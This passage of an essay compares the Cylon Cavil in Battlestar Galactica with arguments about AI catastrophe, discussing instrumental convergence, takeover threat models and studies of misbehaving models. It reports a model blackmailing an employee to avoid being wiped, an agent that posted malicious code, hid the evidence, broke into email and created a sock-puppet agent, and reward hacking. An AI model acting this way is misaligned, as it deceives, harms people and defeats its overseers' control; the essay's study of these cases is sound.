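Cavil's story also resembles that of Oedipus, the Greek king who unknowingly killed his father and married his mother. In the third season the Cylons occupy New Caprica, a planet where the humans have settled, and a Cavil makes Ellen sleep with him in exchange for the freedom of her husband, Saul Tigh, who comes out of prison with one eye. Oedipus put out his own eyes, whereas Cavil, as Sepinwall notes, takes his father's. Moore was delighted by how "sick and twisted" this became once the writers had made Cavil a sort of son to Ellen, and Cavil also has her father's face. Unlike Oedipus, though, Cavil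 knows exactly who Ellen is, while she is unaware of their relationship.

Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, writing in Kiersey and Neumann's *Battlestar Galactica and International Relations* (2013), also thought Cavil had an Oedipus complex and that loathing his creators warped his whole outlook. Jon Bohland made the same point in *'And they have a plan'*, his chapter on genocide in the same book, but focused more on Cavil as a political leader. He compared Cavil to Hitler, Milošević and Pol Pot, whose strength came from exploiting their followers' grievances against other peoples.

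Bohland's comparison helps explain the talk about justice, because Cavil can use the Centurions' suffering to recruit others whether or not he cares about it. The other models believe they are killing their parents, but only because Cavil has hidden their real parents from them, and Templeton concluded that Cavil had invented their motive. A reader of the blog thought this excused the others too easily. They had inherited a war against the humans and a religion that could justify another one, and people who hate a whole race don't much care which of its members are guilty.

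Bohland is less convincing when he says Cavil fits the film stereotype of a remorseless killer who lusts after power. Caprica-Cavil has regrets. And if the Cavils wanted only power, they would have got rid of the Five for good, since nobody is better placed to expose them.

Maureen Ryan of the Chicago Tribune thought Cavil's problem was his refusal to learn. She called him the most flawed of the models: rigid, incurious, and so determined to be right that he would sooner die than live with doubt. In her view, he could leave the humans alone but chooses to hate them. Scarlato's Cavil is almost the opposite, curious enough to want to feel a supernova. Scarlato thinks the tragedy is that Cavil gets rid of the wrong things. He abolishes sleep, which even some transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits) would like to keep, but he holds on to revenge because he can't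 move past the Centurions' enslavement.

These two views can be combined, because Cavil is curious about stars but hardly at all about people. Ryan wrote in February 2009, however, and some of her verdict is out of date. A month later Cavil accepted Tigh's bargain, so he wasn't yet ready to die for his opinions, and in October the film introduced a Cavil who learns something from a human resistance group. This supports her claim that the hatred is a choice, but not her idea that the whole model is incapable of changing.

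### The atheist and the believers

Cavil is the only atheist among the humanoid models, although he works as a priest. In "Lay Down Your Burdens" he calls gods a primitive explanation for why the sun goes down, then concedes that nobody can prove it either way. Many of the Cylons he leads are devout, and some critics blame their religion for the attack. In *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica*, an essay mostly about AI bias and its threat to queer people, Lamarche writes that the Cylons used a code of ethics in the service of their god to justify nearly annihilating humanity. Lamarche warns of machines that adopt an absolute division between right and wrong from the people who build them and then enforce it.

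That may be a fair description of what many of the Cylons told themselves, but it doesn't describe Cavil, who was in charge. Sharp quotes a scene from the occupation of New Caprica in which the Cavils want harsher measures against the humans. "Fear is a key article of faith, as I understand it," one of them remarks. In the same conversation Boomer, a believer, argues for restraint, saying that God wants the Cylons to find a way to live in peace. Cavil is an atheist, but he uses her religion to argue for terror. Bohland also notes that Cavil persuades more religious Cylons that they are carrying out God's will.

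Belief in God hadn't made the Cylons peaceful, and Scarlato didn't think Anders's advice to the Colonies about their machines, "treat them well, keep them close", would be enough by itself. He doubted that artificial life in the real world was bound to rebel. But he thought it important to create sentient machines the right way from the beginning, and he considered kindness and respect a simple but crucial part of that.

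Cavil has no God to be angry with, so he blames Ellen, one of his makers. One of Templeton's readers compared him to Job, who demands an explanation from God in the Bible, and thought that anybody who met their maker would ask the same thing: if you made me imperfect, aren't you responsible for the evil I do? Cavil uses this defence in "No Exit". When Ellen tells him that a perfect machine wouldn't be so petty and jealous, he retorts that any flaws he has are her work. She would have to answer that she gave him free will, which she is so proud of. When the episode first aired, a viewer could reasonably have doubted whether Cavil had much of it. The film suggests that he does, because it shows two Cavils with the same makers and the same design, and one of them puts down his rifle.

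## Would a dangerous AI have to hate the people who made it?

Cavil has personal motives for the extermination. He is jealous of humans, angry with Ellen, and claims to be indignant about how humans treated the Centurions. AI researchers who fear a catastrophe mostly fear a machine that has no feelings about people.

The best-known statement of this fear was published a year before *The Plan*. In a chapter for the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. He was imagining a machine that could rebuild the solar system atom by atom. It wouldn't need robot armies, and people would die unless it specifically took them into account.

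Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). On the "Instrumental Convergence" page of the book's online supplement, they write, "The issue is not malice, but indifference." They expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping humans alive and free.

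Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so even a very intelligent machine could want something strange. Becoming more intelligent would make it better at getting what it wants, without necessarily changing what it wants.

The danger comes from what Bostrom and others call instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help with something else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to petrol, which nearly all drivers need wherever they are going. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarizes Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a rational system with almost any goal would try to become more efficient, protect that goal from changes, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program these aims in. A machine can't make further progress towards its goal once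 it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own life. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), even an agent that only calculated digits of pi would have reason to gather unlimited resources and eliminate threats.

All of this assumes a system that pursues goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that it isn't obvious that every sufficiently intelligent AI must do so. But some current systems do reason in terms of goals in tests. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put several companies' models into a fictional office where they could read the email. In one version, the model was assigned the goal of serving American interests, and the emails revealed that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, quote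 typical reasoning from models that chose blackmail, and the passage expresses no grudge against Kyle: "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability".

### A Cavil who only wants gamma rays

A hypothetical Cavil could have the same intelligence and warships but feel no jealousy, have no opinion of his parents, and want only to sense gamma rays.

Suppose first that he wants to watch a single supernova. He builds a detector and flies to a suitable star. Air absorbs gamma rays, so he has no use for the kind of planet people live on. Once he sees the explosion, he has everything he wants, and the Twelve Colonies may never hear of him.

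Now suppose he wants to sense as many gamma rays as possible. He is never finished, because another detector would always catch a few more. Detectors need metal and power, and sooner or later the handiest source of metal is a planet with people on it. (Nuclear explosions also give off gamma rays, so he might even see some merit in bombing the Colonies, though stars are a much better source.)

Even the first Cavil becomes dangerous if humans can get in his way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance that nervous humans will destroy him before the star explodes. If he moved out of their reach, he would have a 0.1 per cent chance of missing the explosion. Attacking them could remove the threat, but he would have a 5 per cent chance of losing. He moves away. Then he builds more warships, until an attack would have only a 0.01 per cent chance of failing. Attacking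 is now the safest option, so he attacks. He still wants the same thing as before, and he gives no weight to how many people will die.

He might also worry that people who have built one thinking machine could build another, which might want the same metal. Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility of a rival would put a superintelligence under time pressure, since it doesn't control when the rival arrives. The people of the Colonies have already built the Centurions, so this Cavil could reasonably expect them to try again.

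But the universe is large, and he might not bother. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* discusses why an AI wouldn't just leave people alone and mine asteroids. Part of the answer is that the sun holds a lot of energy. If a machine encloses the sun to collect it, life on Earth freezes, even if the machine has no use for Earth.

One reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the gain from using up our sun doesn't settle the matter, because sparing humanity would take so few resources. An advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on causes they barely care about. So even a slight preference for people living or dying would outweigh the small gain from using up their sun.

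If this is right, the machine's feelings do matter, though very little affection would be enough to save everyone. But the argument applies best to a machine that is already rich and secure. While humans can still switch the machine off, leaving them alone is a real risk to its plans. Yudkowsky and Soares also say, in *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount".

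The example is slanted because it gives Cavil only one desire. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents usually have several. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An argument that a machine would be dangerous therefore has to show both that power would be useful to it and that it would accept the ruin of humanity to gain that power. Thorstad finds that the main arguments don't show the second.

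Part of Thorstad's evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training based mostly on chat had worked for models used in chat but not for models acting through software tools, so a model can give the right answer about tumours and still blackmail Kyle. Thorstad's main point still stands, though, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why the other values would be missing or too weak.

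### Would Anders's speech have worked?

Caprica-Cavil lowers his rifle because of what Anders told him about love and the dead. The gamma-ray Cavil could understand every word of the same speech, and might use it to predict where Anders would go next or to win his trust. But the speech wouldn't give him a reason to stop, because Anders's feelings have no bearing on gamma rays.

The speech works on the real Cavil because he already wants the Five to love him, and Anders makes him see that killing humans won't earn their love. The gamma-ray Cavil doesn't think it will, so the speech wouldn't work on him.

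An indifferent machine could reach the film's ending only if somebody first made it care about people. This would preferably happen early, because one of the drives on Omohundro's list is protecting the goal from changes. A Cavil who cared about people would spend less time on gamma rays, so a Cavil whose goal was gamma rays has a reason to resist being made to care. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could care deeply about humans, but they doubt that anyone now knows how to build one that does.

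Ellen built a machine that cared what its makers felt, but it killed billions of people out of jealousy. Caring about its makers is therefore not enough to make a machine safe.

### Machines trained on stories about machines

Real AI systems may resemble Cavil more than the gamma-ray example suggests. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of jealousy, revenge and robots that turn on their makers. The summary of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that such stories "say more about us than they do about language models". That is certainly true of Cavil, since television writers invented him and his conflict with his parents. But the stories are also training data, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

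In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, removing about 9 per cent of the main training text. The third got the ordinary text plus roughly 1 per cent of artificial documents about AIs behaving badly, and the fourth got the same amount about AIs behaving well. These documents took forms such as research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plots.

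The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model. The percentages show how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
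|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made a clear difference, so some of what people write about AI seems to make models behave worse. It is hard to say which part, because the filter removed technical discussion as well as fiction. Adding hostile documents had much less effect. The team generated an average of nearly 2,800 of them for each situation in the first column, where the rate rose by six points. The rate in the second column didn't rise.

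The increase also disappeared after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The model that had seen the extra hostile documents then behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, although hostile documents added late in training did have a lasting effect. The benefit of the good documents lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose badly 9 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The experiment is limited because choosing between two written options is very different from running a sabotage campaign, and because Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each model.

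Anthropic came to a similar view of its blackmail problem. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the fictional office as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned, "most likely" from science fiction, about how AIs behave in such stories. When they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Some showed an AI with good "mental health", which included setting boundaries and handling self-criticism.

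This is good evidence that kind stories help, but weaker evidence that cruel ones caused the problem, because Anthropic didn't retrain Claude without the science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) also quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a description that fits Yudkowsky's warnings about as well as it fits Cavil.

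Ed Finn took up Anthropic's finding in November in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026), where he writes that people have fed these models thousands of frightening stories, novels and film scripts about AI. Battlestar Galactica is presumably among them, but neither experiment measured the effect of a single title, so nobody can say whether it has made any model worse.

People writing about AI still bring up the series. In her Salon article *“Battlestar Galactica” had Cylons — We have AI* (2026), Melanie McFarland recalls that the 2003 miniseries aired while America was still reeling from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that it showed humans "broadsided by an enemy they didn't take seriously enough". This warning doesn't depend on the enemy's motives, so it applies to an indifferent machine as well as to a vengeful one. McFarland is writing about the series, and it is hard to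 credit The Plan with any of the series' influence. The film added the idea that the attack grew out of one man's family quarrel, which is the part of the story that applies least well to real AI.

### Training for high scores

Paul Christiano's worry about AI doesn't depend on hostile stories or resentment. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them have about as much chance as one person against the American military. He puts the odds at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible.

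Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the problem lies in training, which rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping anyone. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for having as few dry tomato plants in view as possible. The agent put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry plants. An agent can fail in this way without hating the people who wanted the plants watered.

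More capable systems can do worse things for a score. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. "It ran into humans as an obstacle," he said. According to Field, the agent hid the evidence, broke into the email of the person who maintained the code, and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. Galactica-Cavil also works through false identities, but he badly wants certain people to admit they were wrong, while the Claude agent, in Christiano's account, was only trying to finish the task.

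In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week, Christiano expects better grading to help with this for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes the AIs themselves will find the solution.
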